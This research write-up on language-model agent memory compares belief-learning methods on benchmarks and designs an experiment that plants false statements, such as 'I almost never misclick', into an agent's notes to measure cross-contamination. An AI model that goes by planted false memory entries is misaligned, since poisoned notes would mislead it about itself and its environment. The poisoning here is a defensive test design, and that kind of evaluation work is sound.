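The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by agents whose prompts contain no memory of earlier episodes. The "no learned rules" agent uses the same model to act and to predict. WorldEvolver, a rival system, also learns about its environment but doesn't require independent confirmation. In MiniGrid, a grid of rooms with a locked door, the key that opens the door changes halfway through without warning.

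| Test and model | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 76.1 |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 53.3 | 65.6 | 71.1 |
| MiniGrid, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 79.2 |

In another test, agents had to measure crystals and work out the formula for a reactor's frequency. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other methods completed none.

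This advantage shrinks when agents can also see raw records of earlier actions and their results. On ALFWorld with GPT-5.4, these records cut EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver from 14.2 points to 4.5, a lead that could be due to chance. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) similarly found that keeping usable evidence mattered more than adding structure to it.

In ablations on MiniGrid, removing experiments from the cycle reduced success from 79.2 to 0.4 per cent. On a different set of layouts, dropping the requirement for independent confirmation made almost no difference (68.3 against 69.6 per cent). That requirement would stop an agent from making a rule out of one failed click. But MiniGrid always responds to an action in the same way, so one observation is usually enough. Confirmation may matter more where the cause of a failure is ambiguous.

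Confirmation also wouldn't catch a consistent fault in the agent. If its clicks always land ten pixels too low, failures on two sites in two sessions could establish the rule that submit buttons don't respond. The rule would correctly predict what happens when this agent clicks, but the buttons themselves would work.

An agent can make a similar mistake when it tries to refute a belief. In a test about growing plants, an early version of EvoBelief discarded a correct rule about nutrients because nothing had grown, but nothing could grow because the soil contained no seed. The revised version counts a missing plant against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited. Likewise, an unchanged page should count against a belief about the button only once the agent knows that its click registered.

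### What links to evidence add

Beliefs in one store can rationally depend on beliefs in the other, and links between notes could preserve that dependence where complete separation would remove it. In an example from *PACMI* (2026), an agent learns that a hotel is sold out. The program marks the old memory of a free room as out of date, then follows its links and flags for checking the claim that relied on it. A link from "the submit button is broken" to "I am bad at forms" could work the same way across two stores. If an engineer confirmed that the button was broken, the program would flag the self-description, because the failure that prompted it would then have another explanation.

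Recording the reasons for a belief can also save effort. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that agents with such records made 37 per cent fewer verification calls in the main test than agents that rechecked everything, and were nearly as safe.

But a link doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the note. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that models sometimes combined plausible facts into a claim that the history didn't support. It also found that nearly 60 per cent of the memories with insufficient citations had support elsewhere in the history, and that more detailed checks sometimes rejected valid memories.

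Blocking a doubtful note may not lead to a correct answer. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), tracking sources made a model much less likely to repeat outdated answers, but no more likely to be correct until it also received a verified replacement. When corrections were missing or unreliable, the full method lowered accuracy from 38 to 21 per cent. A test should therefore count correct answers as well as false beliefs avoided.

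### A test with planted statements

An experimenter could test both remedies together by planting a false statement about either the agent or its environment and measuring how often it changes beliefs about the other. The four arms use one store or two, each with or without links to evidence. In the linked arms, every note cites the lines of the log it is about. The unlinked arms have the same log but no citations. All four arms have the same entries, number of model calls, limit on retrieved text, and instruction to check notes against the log.

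An experimenter can test whether an agent's beliefs about itself contaminate its beliefs about the environment by reusing the earlier example of a log with 30 misses in 100 clicks and planting "I almost never misclick" in the agent's notes about itself. After one more click fails, the experimenter asks the agent how likely it is that the button is broken. The answer should still be about 14 per cent. A trial counts as contaminated if the answer is above 50 per cent with the planted sentence but not with a neutral sentence of the same length. Repeating some trials with two neutral sentences would show how often the answer changes by chance.

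To test the other direction, the experimenter plants the false statement "Half the buttons on this site are broken" in the notes about a site where every button works, then asks the agent how often it misclicks. The answer should stay near 30 per cent. A trial counts as contaminated if the planted sentence moves the estimate by more than, say, 10 points compared with a neutral one. In both directions, the experimenter should also record whether the agent clicks again, asks for help or gives up, because models sometimes act on a note they have described as doubtful.

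The experiment needs an exact definition of "separate." If the program retrieves the same notes and only prints them under two headings, the experiment tests only the effect of the headings. Giving each store its own share of the retrieved text also tests whether separation keeps one store's notes from crowding out the other's. Two further arms, with the notes divided at random between two stores, would show whether any benefit comes from sorting them by subject. The program should log every retrieval, as in the benchmark by Li and colleagues on shared memory, so that the experimenter can tell whether the false note failed to reach the model or reached it and had no effect.

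Some trials should also test whether accurate information about the agent can still change its beliefs about the environment. In these, the program removes the log and gives the agent a true note that it misclicks 30 per cent of the time. Its estimate for the button should fall towards 14 per cent. If separate stores reduce contamination but also prevent this change, they have only hidden information from the agent.

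The number of trials depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the false statement contaminates 30 per cent of trials with one store, and the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of trials per arm:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80)]² / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 293.2

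The 0.25 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen significance level and power. Rounding up gives 294 trials per arm, or 2,352 for four arms and both directions. Detecting a fall of 2.3 points, the size of CreaMem's gain, would take about 6,100 trials per arm. Detecting a 10-point change in the benefit of separation due to links would take roughly twice 294 trials per arm, because that comparison includes the random variation of four arms instead of two.

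The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so each one should start from a fresh copy of the stores and use a different scenario. If the experimenter ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and answers to the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials would give only slightly more information than 100 independent ones. *EvoBelief* acknowledges a similar problem in its MiniGrid results, where episodes in the same run share beliefs but the significance tests treat them as independent.

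Planting finished notes skips the step where the agent decides what to blame for a failure. *MemForm* (2026) distinguishes false content written straight into memory from false evidence that an agent learns from. To include that step, the experimenter could secretly shift the agent's clicks in some trials and disable the button in others, then let the agent write its own notes. The experimenter knows the true cause, so can score each note before the program files it. Each note would then go into both the single store and the separate ones, so any later difference between those arms would have to come from how the program stored and retrieved the notes.
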